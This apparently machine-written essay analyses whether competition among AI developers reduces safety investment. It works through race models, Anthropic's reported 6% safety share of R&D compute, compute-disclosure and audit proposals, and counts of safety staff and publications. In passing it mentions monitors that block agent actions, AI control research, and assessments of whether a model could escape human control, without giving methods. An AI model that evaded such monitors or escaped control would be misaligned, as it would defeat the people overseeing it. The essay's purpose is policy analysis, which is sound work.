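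Decent evidence suggests that companies copy one another's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards when they work better than its own and cost about the same. The practice may be spreading in China. Thorbecke cites an analysis that found published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report that includes outside tests, and DeepSeek has paid a third party to assess whether a model could escape human control. But Beijing is also planning an AI law, so imitation may not be the main cause.

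Adler objects that a race to the top doesn't reach every developer. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic's, and one careless developer could still cause a disaster.

Cost is a bigger problem, and I think it is decisive for the most expensive precautions. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months and that the delay had real commercial consequences. A company can make that kind of sacrifice occasionally. Anthropic found its current safeguards affordable, but it warns that stricter ones might be impossible without collective action. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) called this one of the industry's most dramatic policy shifts. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic will now adopt some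 stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), replies that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones.

Copying can also lower standards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that if companies judge their own risks against their rivals', one defector could lead many others to weaken their safeguards at once. Published frameworks reveal little about safety budgets, since a small team can write one.

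### Less decisive races and cheaper compute

In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, even a tiny lead guarantees a win. Emery and colleagues add luck, so in their two-team version, a team that leads by an amount k has odds of e^(mk) to 1 of winning, where m is decisiveness and e is about 2.718. When m is infinite, their model is the same as the 2013 model.

When capabilities are public, teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close take fewer precautions. The first effect is stronger when decisiveness (m) is low, and public knowledge then leaves the teams better off than when each knows only its own capability. In the example that Emery and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. At m = 6, a team that drops every precaution is favored by about 400 to 1 over an equally capable and fully careful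 rival. Real AI markets are surely less decisive than that, which is a good reason to want developers to publish their compute figures.

The case of very low decisiveness matters more for whether competition causes a safety shortfall. As m approaches zero, cutting corners hardly helps a team win, so both teams choose full safety and competition does not reduce it.

Cheaper compute can also help. Under Jensen and colleagues' condition, a lower price makes a safe outcome more likely if θ < α/β. Suppose safety and performance both improve with the square root of compute and θ is 0.5. A developer that doubles its compute without changing the split between safety and performance then improves its odds of avoiding a disaster by 19%. Jensen and colleagues point to evidence that language models trained to be helpful and those trained to be harmless improve similarly with size, which is consistent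 with a low θ.

### Larger budgets

Competition may also bring in money for safety. Investors put billions into AI companies because they hope to back a winner, and some of that money pays for safety researchers and chips. Anthropic argues in its policy that a company that falls behind would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

If racing triples a developer's compute and halves its safety share from 12% to 6%, the developer still does 50% more safety work. But its capabilities compute rises 3.2-fold, and more capable systems may be harder to make safe. In the square-root example with θ = 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 8%. They improve only if θ is below about 0.35. The budget argument is therefore right that safety work increases, but the increase may not make a disaster less likely.

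This case also holds only if competition is the source of the extra money. Competition attracts investors, but it also lowers prices. If a few leading companies agreed to slow down, they might spend less on research and earn more from each customer.

### Coordination that protects profits

Critics of the proposed slowdown suspect that its purpose is to protect the large AI companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call these companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Critics in Allyn (2026), *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, say a slowdown could entrench the frontier labs just as others are trying to catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the American companies' warnings come as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial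 edge. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the same companies are still expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and not a neutral source, but that observation is fair.

An agreement that companies make out of self-interest could still improve safety, because a company might accept a minimum level of safety spending in return for less competition. The effect depends on the terms. If the agreement limits only speed, the companies could use the freed chips and staff to serve customers, or save the money. They might then spend no more on safety than they do now, and by that measure the shortfall under competition would be zero.

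Lawfare argues that fear of antitrust enforcement can also deter companies from even genuine safety cooperation. ProMarket notes that American companies can ask the Department of Justice for its view of a planned collaboration before they begin, which would give officials a chance to check whether it would improve safety.

### Telling the two views apart

A test of whether competition cuts safety investment should track work on preventing catastrophes separately from work on reliability and security, because total safety investment can rise while work on catastrophes falls. The test could follow a developer whose lead suddenly shrinks, for example after a rival releases a much better model. If competition cuts safety investment, work on catastrophes should lose compute and staff to capabilities work over the following months, even if spending on reliability and security goes up. Otherwise,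 it should keep its share.

The laws that apply to the developer, its customers and its stage of testing would have to stay roughly the same, and several such episodes would be better than one. Regular compute disclosures could supply the data, but only if they separated work on preventing catastrophes from work on product reliability.

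## Measuring the safety share of spending and compute

Anthropic has come closest to publishing such a disclosure. Its September 2026 figure for safety work, about 6% of R&D compute, covers July 13 to July 20 and combines all safety work, so it can't show whether work on catastrophes is shrinking relative to work on reliability. Even as an overall safety share, its meaning depends on what Anthropic counted.

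### Records and rules

A developer's accounts and compute logs could each provide an estimate of its safety share. The accounts record spending on items such as chips, cloud rental and salaries. Auditors check them, but a cloud computing invoice looks the same whether the developer used the chips for interpretability or for training its next model. The compute logs record which jobs ran on the chips and for how long. They are more useful because they can also show who started a job and what code it ran, but someone still has to decide whether the job was safety work.

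The calculation is a weighted sum:

safety share = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here c is the cost or computing power of each job, and w, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the job that counts as safety. The values of c come from records, but people have to choose w, which is hardest for jobs with capability spillover. Suppose a lab uses 6% of its R&D compute on work that only makes models safer, 10% on work that makes them both safer and more capable, and 84% on pure capabilities work. The safety share is 6% if w is 0 for the mixed work (a strict rule), 11% if w is 0.5, and 16% if w is 1 (a broad rule).

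Even when both sides of the comparison follow the same rule, this choice affects the shortfall unless coordination would change both kinds of safety work in the same proportion. It may well not, because developers already have commercial reasons to do the mixed kind. Suppose that under coordination the lab would double its pure safety work from 6% to 12% and leave the mixed work at 10%. The strict rule, which counts only pure safety work, then gives a shortfall of 1 − 6/12, or 50%, which is within the published range of 30 to 60 percent. The broad rule, which counts both kinds, gives 1 − 16/22, or 27%, which is below that range.

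### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic released its compute figure along with measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Wheatley explains that Anthropic tracks compute partly because the allocation shows where a developer is concentrating its efforts and how that changes over time.

Anthropic estimated how much of the computing power it used for AI R&D during the week went to safety research. The company calls the estimate conservative, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Work that improves both capabilities and safety doesn't count as safety research. Neither does a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous or forbidden uses.

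Leaving out mixed work could greatly lower the measured safety share. If a tenth of the other 94% of R&D compute also made models safer, counting it would raise Anthropic's safety share from the published 6% to 15.4%. Outsiders cannot tell whether a tenth is too high or too low.

Monitoring can also use a lot of compute. One of Anthropic's systems checks what an AI agent is about to do and can stop it. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff examine roughly the 50 most urgent. An estimate of the safety share that omits monitors like these leaves out compute use that grows with the number of agents.

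Anthropic warns that safety research's share of compute isn't a direct measure of effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training. For example, an interpretability team might spend months studying one finished model on a small number of chips.

News reports disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the R&D that AI itself performs, which would be double the overall safety share of 6% that both outlets report. EconoTimes describes it as the share of R&D compute that AI-driven research uses, which is not a measure of safety work. Both readings are plausible. The second fits EconoTimes's report that Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, since a company considering such a limit would want to know how much they use now. The 12% is not reliable as a safety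 share until it is clear which reading is right.

One week is a short sample because a lab's largest computing jobs come and go. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for R&D, including 6 for safety and 40 for a large training run. When the run ends and its chips go to serving customers, the safety share rises from 6% to 10%, even though safety still uses 6 units. The share would also jump in the weeks before a release if the lab did most of its safety testing then. A year of weekly figures would smooth out these swings.

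Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalise from, since it presents safety as its reason for existing. Its rivals might well devote less compute to safety, though a rival with a looser definition of safety work could report more. IT之家 notes that the measurements are prototypes and that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. For now, the 6% is the company's own estimate. It is not comparable with OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20%, which was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by then.

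### Logging, converting and classifying

The main purpose of Dean and Larsen's plan for regular disclosures is to verify a slowdown, which affects many of the choices in it.

Dean and Larsen's plan would have each developer log everything that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange feeds into training.

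Links between jobs are becoming more important because when an AI agent launches a hundred experiments, there may be no person who knows what each was for. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Newer chips do more computation per hour than older ones, so the developer then converts all the hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. This lowers the safety share if safety researchers tend to get older chips. Suppose they use 100,000 hours on H100s, while capabilities teams use 900,000 hours on a chip 2.5 times as fast. Safety has 10% of the raw hours but only 4.3% of the converted hours. Dean and Larsen ask developers to publish their conversion ratios, which would let readers redo the conversion.

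The developer also has to estimate how much compute is idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Idle compute makes up 7% of the total in Dean and Larsen's mock example. If those chips were all waiting for research jobs and the developer counted them as R&D compute, the share of R&D compute outside capabilities work would fall from 5.9% to 5.3%.

AI systems then classify some of the jobs, and people classify others. Anthropic already uses a similar method to measure automation. It grouped about 15,000 research tasks from its July records, Claude studied how the company carries them out, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. Using AI saves a great deal of labour, but a company that classifies its own work with its own model needs an outside check.

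An entry in Dean and Larsen's mock log shows how hard it can be to tell whether compute was used for safety. It records 12,400 chip-hours for an evaluation script and a set of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. The job might test whether a model misbehaves or measure its progress at coding. Checking the job's code and who owns it would help determine which, but some jobs do both.

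Taken literally, Dean and Larsen's "any positive effect" rule is stricter than Anthropic's practice of leaving out work that advances both aims, because even an interpretability experiment with a small accidental benefit to capabilities would count as capabilities work. Their list of categories is slightly more lenient, allowing non-capabilities R&D to have "minimal" effects on capabilities. They think the exact definition matters little as long as developers can't use the exempt category to make large capability gains. But the definition does matter when measuring a safety share, since changing it raised the share from 6% to 16% in the example above.

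The exempt category includes more than safety work. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which would make every developer's safety share zero. They prefer a more complicated rule, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety. It exempts both narrow safety work and narrow product development, which could include improving a billing page. Treating all exempt R&D as safety work therefore overstates the safety share by the amount of exempt product development, while the strict treatment of mixed work lowers it.

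Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible, which makes sense if the goal is to limit compute. But a team that spends a month planning how to respond if a model escapes human control would add almost nothing to a safety share based on compute.

Dean and Larsen's mock company uses about the same share of R&D compute outside capabilities work as Anthropic reported using for safety. Dean and Larsen made up their numbers to illustrate the format, so the similarity is not evidence that 6% is typical.

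### Publishing and auditing the figures

Dean and Larsen propose that each developer publish, along with the breakdown itself, its method, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The projects would be drawn at random, weighted by compute, so that readers could estimate how much of the compute outside that category is mislabelled. If all 30 were labelled correctly, readers could be 95% confident that the mislabelled share was below 10%. If three were mislabelled, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

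That sample can reveal capabilities work that a company has labelled as something else, but not safety work inside the capabilities category, where a strict rule puts everything with spillover. Estimating the safety share would require a second sample, drawn from the capabilities category.

Dean and Larsen suggest reporting the figures initially in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability, so that misreporting has consequences. They acknowledge that executives could still lie, staff could conceal things from their leaders, and companies could learn to game the categories. But they expect the requirement to prompt a lot of internal checking, because a chief executive won't want to publish a false figure by accident.

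Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that the outside auditor must check that the compute it can see follows the claimed breakdown and that the company isn't using more compute elsewhere. Hidden chips could defeat a slowdown, but they distort a safety share less than mislabelling does. Suppose a developer discloses 100 units of R&D compute, 6 of which go to safety. If it hides another 20 units of capabilities work, it will report a safety share of 6% when the true share is 5%. If it instead labels 6 units of capabilities work as safety, it will report 12% when the true share is 6%.

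Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. That would be quite accurate for checking capabilities compute but poor for measuring safety work. In the mock example, capabilities R&D gets 64% of compute, and a 6% error in that figure is nearly four points, enough to nearly double or nearly eliminate the 4% that goes to other R&D. If the 6% means points of total compute, the error is larger than that whole 4%. A developer with no reason to cheat should manage a smaller error. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

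### How much the definition matters

An invented lab shows how far the safety share can move without any change in the data. In two weeks it uses 1,000 units of compute:

- 300 units serve customers and 50 sit idle.
- 480 go to capabilities research and training.
- 80 go to training that improves the model's behaviour, by teaching it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.
- 40 go to interpretability, red-teaming and other safety research that doesn't make the model more capable.
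- 40 run safeguard classifiers, and 10 go to security, mostly for scanning code and looking for intruders.

R&D compute is 600 units, made up of capabilities work, behaviour training and safety research. Classifiers and security are running costs, so when they count as safety, they have to be added to both the numerator and the denominator of the safety share.

| What counts as safety | Units | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
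|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 40 | 6.7% | 4% |
| Safety research and security | 50 | 8.2% | 5% |
| Safety research and classifiers | 80 | 12.5% | 8% |
| Safety research and behaviour training | 120 | 20% | 12% |
| All of these | 170 | 26.2% | 17% |

Using the same compute logs, a lab that wanted to look responsible could report a safety share of 26% and a critic could report 4%, without either falsifying anything. The share depends on which work is counted as safety. Including behaviour training changes it most because that training uses a lot of compute. Including security changes it least, but security would matter more in a measure of spending because much of what a company spends on it goes to staff and equipment.

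The right definition depends on the question. It seems wrong to leave behaviour training out of a measure of how much a developer does to make its models safe, since teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is alignment work by any ordinary definition. The narrow figure is more informative about what competition cuts, because it excludes training that a racing developer would keep for commercial reasons. A developer can serve both purposes by publishing the entries separately so that readers can add them up.

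### What company filings reveal

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their accounts, so their filings might be a better source than voluntary disclosures. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26, presents safety on its opening pages as a matter of governance. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have expertise in AI safety and other fields can elect a majority of the board.

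Safety also appears among the business risks in Anthropic's S-1. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a warning that employees who joined for the safety mission might leave if they felthe company wasn't living up to it. This is some evidence that neglecting safety would hurt Anthropic, though companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages.

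The financial figures are much less help because none of them separates safety from other work. Nolan reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026 and 5,300 employees at the end of September. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the filing, reports that compute and infrastructure cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, down from $2.51 in early 2025. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total R&D expense, but not how much of the research was about safety.

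Other sources also don't report safety spending separately. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Accounts like theirs can help an analyst divide R&D spending between compute and staff, but safety work uses both. In Epoch AI's spending breakdowns, safety work can fall into any of the four categories. Alignment experiments use R&D compute, misuse classifiers use other compute, red-teamers' salaries count as staff spending, and physical security for server rooms falls under everything else. These breakdowns provide several good denominators for calculating a safety share, but no figure for safety spending.

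Epoch AI also estimates computing power directly, without using the accounts. Its AI chip data measure the compute each developer uses, which can differ widely from the compute it owns. Parekh notes, for example, that Anthropic's commitments include about $161 billion in leases for Google's chips and about $115 billion with Google Cloud. A count by owner could credit some of Anthropic's research to Google. But the totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* combine research, training and inference (answering requests). Multiplying Anthropic's total by 6% would overstate its safety compute, because the 6% applies only to R&D.

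### Turning 6% into dollars

A rough dollar estimate of Anthropic's safety compute requires an assumption about how much of its compute and infrastructure bill went to R&D, because that figure is missing. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, so at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the bill was about $5.6 billion, or $428 million a week. If half of that went to R&D, R&D compute cost $214 million a week and safety's 6% was about $13 million a week, or $670 million a year.

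The annual figure would be $400 million if R&D accounted for 30% of the bill, and about $940 million if it accounted for 70%. Even if every chip were used for R&D and none for serving customers, the figure would be only $1.3 billion.

The calculation combines numbers that don't quite match:

- The costs are for April to June, and the 6% is for a week in mid-July. Compute costs had quadrupled in a year, or grown about 12% a month. The middle of the quarter was two months before the July week, so the weekly bill may have been about 26% higher by then.
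- The bill covers all compute and infrastructure, while the 6% is a share of R&D compute. This is the most serious mismatch, because the answer is proportional to whatever R&D fraction one assumes.
- The 6% is a share of computing power, not of cost. If safety teams use chips that cost less per unit of computing, their share of the bill is smaller.
- The annual figure treats one week as typical of 52.
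- The 6% leaves out classifiers, mixed work and everybody's salary, so the result isn't Anthropic's safety budget.

Adjusting for growth raises the middle estimate from $670 million to about $840 million a year. Anthropic's narrowly defined safety research was probably using compute at a rate of between $400 million and $1.2 billion a year in mid-2026. The calculation should exclude the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on compute, because most of that spending falls in future years.

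### Compute, payroll and total budget

The same safety compute is a much smaller share of Anthropic's total spending. Parekh gives an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter, which implies operating costs of about $10.6 billion. If half the compute bill went to R&D, safety's 6% share cost $167 million, or 1.6% of operating costs. Safety's true share of total spending is higher because it includes safety researchers' salaries, but the filing's headline figures don't list those separately.

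Safety work probably takes a larger share of payroll than of compute. Suppose a developer has a budget of $10 billion, with $4 billion for R&D compute, $3 billion for other compute, $2 billion for staff and $1 billion for everything else. If it spends 6% of its R&D compute budget ($240 million) and 15% of its payroll ($300 million) on safety, safety's share is 3.4% of all compute spending, 5.4% of the total budget, and 9% of R&D compute and payroll combined.

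Safety's share of the total budget is an average of its shares in each category, weighted by the category's cost. It can therefore fall even if safety's share of every category stays the same. Suppose the developer doubles both kinds of compute the next year and keeps the same staff. Safety still gets 6% of R&D compute and 15% of payroll, but its share of the total budget falls from 5.4% to 4.6% because the extra money went to categories where its share is low.

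If the chips were bought to race rivals, a comparison of the two years would show competition intensifying and the safety share falling by about a seventh. But no manager would have taken a chip or a researcher away from safety, and safety spending would have risen from $540 million to $780 million. Comparing the compute and payroll shares separately would avoid mistaking the lower overall share for a diversion of resources from safety. Developers' logs could supply the compute share, but outsiders mostly have to count people to estimate the payroll share.

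## Measuring the safety share of staff and publications

*Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's online summary of Olson's March 2026 column, reports that about 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. In the column, Olson called the count of safety staff a rough estimate.

Olson didn't disclose the counting method or define a safety role, according to Mentat. The term could cover alignment researchers, red-teamers, content moderators and policy staff. The count would overstate safety research if it included moderators and policy staff, and understate it if it left out people who work on safety part-time. If 1,000 of the companies' engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add the equivalent of 100 full-time staff and raise the share from 3.4% to 4.3%.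 As a measure of all safety work, 3.4% is probably too low, because many people who train models to behave well don't have "safety" in their job titles.

The four companies also differ too much for an average to describe any of them. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

### All employees or only researchers

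Many of the 11,000 employees don't do research. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles*, a newsletter article, reports that about 40% of the open roles at Anthropic and OpenAI were in sales and related work. At Google DeepMind, which can leave distribution to the rest of Google, the figure was 6%. Job adverts show whom a company wants to hire, not who already works there, so these percentages are only a hint about the workforce. The safety share depends heavily on how many employees count as research staff:

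| Denominator | People | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Everyone outside sales, if sales is 40% of staff | 6,600 | 5.7% |
| Research staff, if they are half of all staff | 5,500 | 6.8% |
| Research staff, if they are a quarter of all staff | 2,750 | 13.6% |

The numerator should also count only research staff. If 100 of the 373 safety staff work on policy or moderation, excluding them lowers the figure in the last row to 9.9%.

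Research staff is a better denominator than all employees for comparing safety investment under competition and coordination. If a developer with 4,000 employees, 200 of them in safety, hires 1,000 salespeople to win customers from a rival, safety's share of all employees falls from 5% to 4%. That looks like a 20% shortfall, although every researcher is still doing the same job. Safety's share of research staff would stay the same. That share is also easier to compare with a share of R&D compute, such as Anthropic's 6%, because R&D compute excludes the chips that serve customers.

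### A count of the whole field

A 2025 estimate put the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler listed organisations and guessed the size of each after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output. At AI companies, the compiler counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

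One reader was surprised that the data showed so few safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 counted. The compiler agreed that the method could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time. A third reader noticed that the new edition had raised the figures for past years, apparently because the compiler kept finding people who had already been in the field. That reader inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100% higher than the count, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 600.

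Olson's figure gives the readers some support. If 373 people worked on safety at four companies, they would equal 62% of the 600 technical FTEs that the compiler had spread over about 70 organisations. The field count probably missed many company staff, and Olson probably included people who don't do technical research, but the two totals are too rough to show which matters more.

Even an accurate count of safety researchers across the field wouldn't show what share of developers' staff work on safety. If 20 safety researchers leave a developer for a nonprofit, the field stays the same size, but the developer's safety share falls.

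### What the companies publish

Counting publications requires no cooperation from the companies and no guesses about job titles. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021, and the DeepMind papers to 2023.

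Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini language models, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a series of joined straight lines to each company's results to estimate how the safety share changed over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke called the fall "very robust" and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023.

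The fall may only reflect where Anthropic posts its work. A reader pointed out that many of its safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program didn't search, and listed 15 examples. If Anthropic's main site carried 30 posts in a year, 10 of them about safety, the measured share would be 33%. Adding 15 safety posts from the alignment blog would raise it to 56%. If Anthropic gradually moved its safety posts to that blog, the measured share would fall even if the company published more safety research every year. Finke offers another innocent explanation, that the product teams have become more vocal.

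The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year. Even with 20 posts in a year, half of them about safety, a 90% confidence interval would extend about 18 percentage points in either direction. Fitting a curve helps by drawing on neighbouring years, but it can't make up for so few posts.

Rounding adds another error. If the model gives each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, the expected count is four, but rounding each probability to the nearest whole number gives a count of zero. Adding up the unrounded probabilities would avoid this.

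### Selective publication

A company decides what to publish, and it has more reason to keep capabilities research secret than safety research. If a is the fraction of safety work it publishes and b is the fraction of everything else, then

published odds = true odds × (a ÷ b)

where the odds are the amount of safety work divided by the amount of other work. A lab that devotes 6% of its research to safety has true odds of 6 to 94. If it publishes half of its safety work and a twentieth of the rest, the published odds are ten times higher, and safety makes up 39% of what outsiders see.

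Competition probably lowers b, since a published discovery helps rivals. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

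Counting publications can give the wrong direction for competition's effect on safety research, because competition may also change how much of its other research a lab publishes. Suppose a coordinated lab would devote 12% of its research to safety, and would publish half of that work and a fifth of everything else. Safety would be about 25% of its publications. Suppose the same lab under competition would devote 6% to safety and still publish half of it, but publish only a twentieth of everything else. Safety would then be about 39% of its publications, even though safety's share of the research had halved.

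### Papers of different sizes

Counting each publication once treats a short experiment and the report on a new flagship model as equal amounts of work. Suppose two people spend three months on each of ten safety papers (60 person-months in total), and 200 people spend six months building a model and writing one technical report about it (1,200 person-months). Safety then accounts for 91% of the publications but 5% of the labour.

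Finke considers this the biggest fault of the analysis and suggests using preprints (papers posted before formal review) instead of blog posts. Weighting each paper by its number of authors would help further, although author lists don't show how long each person worked.

The difference between a blog and a paper index is another reason not to rank the three companies by these shares. A company puts on its blog what it wants the public to notice, while a paper index includes work that few people outside the specialty will read. If a lab has written 100 papers, 20 of them about safety, the safety share of its index is 20%. If its blog covers 10 of the safety papers and 8 of the others, the safety share of its blog is 56%.

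Finke thinks Google DeepMind's index reflects how its researchers spend their time better than the two blogs do. A reader objected that the index includes much scientific work unrelated to the company's Gemini models. Companies can publish such work freely because it reveals little to rivals in language models, and it lowers Google DeepMind's measured safety share compared with companies that do less science. For measuring a shortfall, the reader's objection is stronger than Finke's point, because the relevant share is the fraction of work on frontier models that goes to safety. The companies publish little of their non-safety work on those models.

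### Safety papers across machine learning

A public tracker launched in 2026 avoids mixing blogs with papers. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, reliability, ethics or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

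| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share rose about 25-fold and the number of safety papers 111-fold. Interpretability is the largest category, with 657 papers. Some of the rise may come from labelling, because as AI safety became more prominent, researchers had more reason to mention it in the abstracts of papers they would have written anyway.

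The tracker also misses work that isn't published at these conferences. It found only nine papers on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Researchers often publish such work as blog posts, reports or preprints.

Most of the papers come from outside the companies in the race. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 safety papers, OpenAI researchers 74, and Anthropic researchers 51. Together that is at most 232 papers, or 10% of the total, and fewer if any were written jointly by researchers from these companies. The tracker doesn't count these companies' other papers, so it can't be used to calculate what share of each company's papers are about safety. University departments face much less pressure to release a model before their rivals do, so their growing interest in safety is little help in judging how developers respond to that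 pressure.

### Research without researchers

Headcounts are becoming a worse measure of research effort because AI systems now do much of the work. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, as measured on a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家, at the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

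AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the research that Anthropic measured, though Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of it, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so it was running more than five agents per employee, and headcounts don't include these agents.

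Agents can't simply be added to a headcount. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which agents worked on one research problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute. They closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the target, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents took ten times as many hours to get about four times as far, so they made less progress per hour, but a company can run thousands of agents at once.

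AI labour would leave the safety share unchanged if it helped safety and capabilities researchers equally. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, a safety share of 10%. If AI triples the output of the capabilities researchers but raises that of the safety researchers by only half, the lab does the work of 150 safety researchers and 2,700 capabilities researchers, and safety's share of the work falls to 5.3%. If AI instead triples the output of the safety researchers and raises that of the capabilities researchers by half, safety's share of the work rises to 18%, although its share of headcount is 10% in both cases.

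It isn't clear whether AI agents help safety research or capabilities research more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training. Agents are already strong at engineering, which probably favours capabilities work because large training runs need so much of it. Some safety work, such as running thousands of attacks on a model's safeguards, is also easy to hand to agents. Deciding whether a model's good behaviour is sincere is harder to hand over, partly because nobody can check the answer against a known result.

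METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). It attributed much of the increase to AI's help, but cautioned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is about right, a safety team that kept pace with the capabilities teams in headcount could still fall behind in output.

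The 26% figure can't be used to correct a headcount, however. A participant in a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that the fraction of work done by AI is a nearly useless measure because having AI changes "*what work* a company does". Suppose people at a lab complete 100 tasks a week, and AI agents then add 35 experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run. AI now does 26% of the tasks without having replaced any human work, and the extra experiments may be worth very little.

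It would be more useful to know how safety and capabilities researchers divide their time and how much of each group's budget goes to compute instead of salaries. As AI systems do more of the labour, more of the safety effort will appear in compute logs, so the compute share will become a better measure of that effort than it is now.

### Change over time

Olson's count covers a single date, so it can't show a trend. According to Mentat, news reports a few days after the column said that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce within the year. If it does, it will have to hire nearly 200 more safety staff to keep its safety share constant. With 250 safety staff after that expansion, OpenAI would have more safety labour but a lower safety share.

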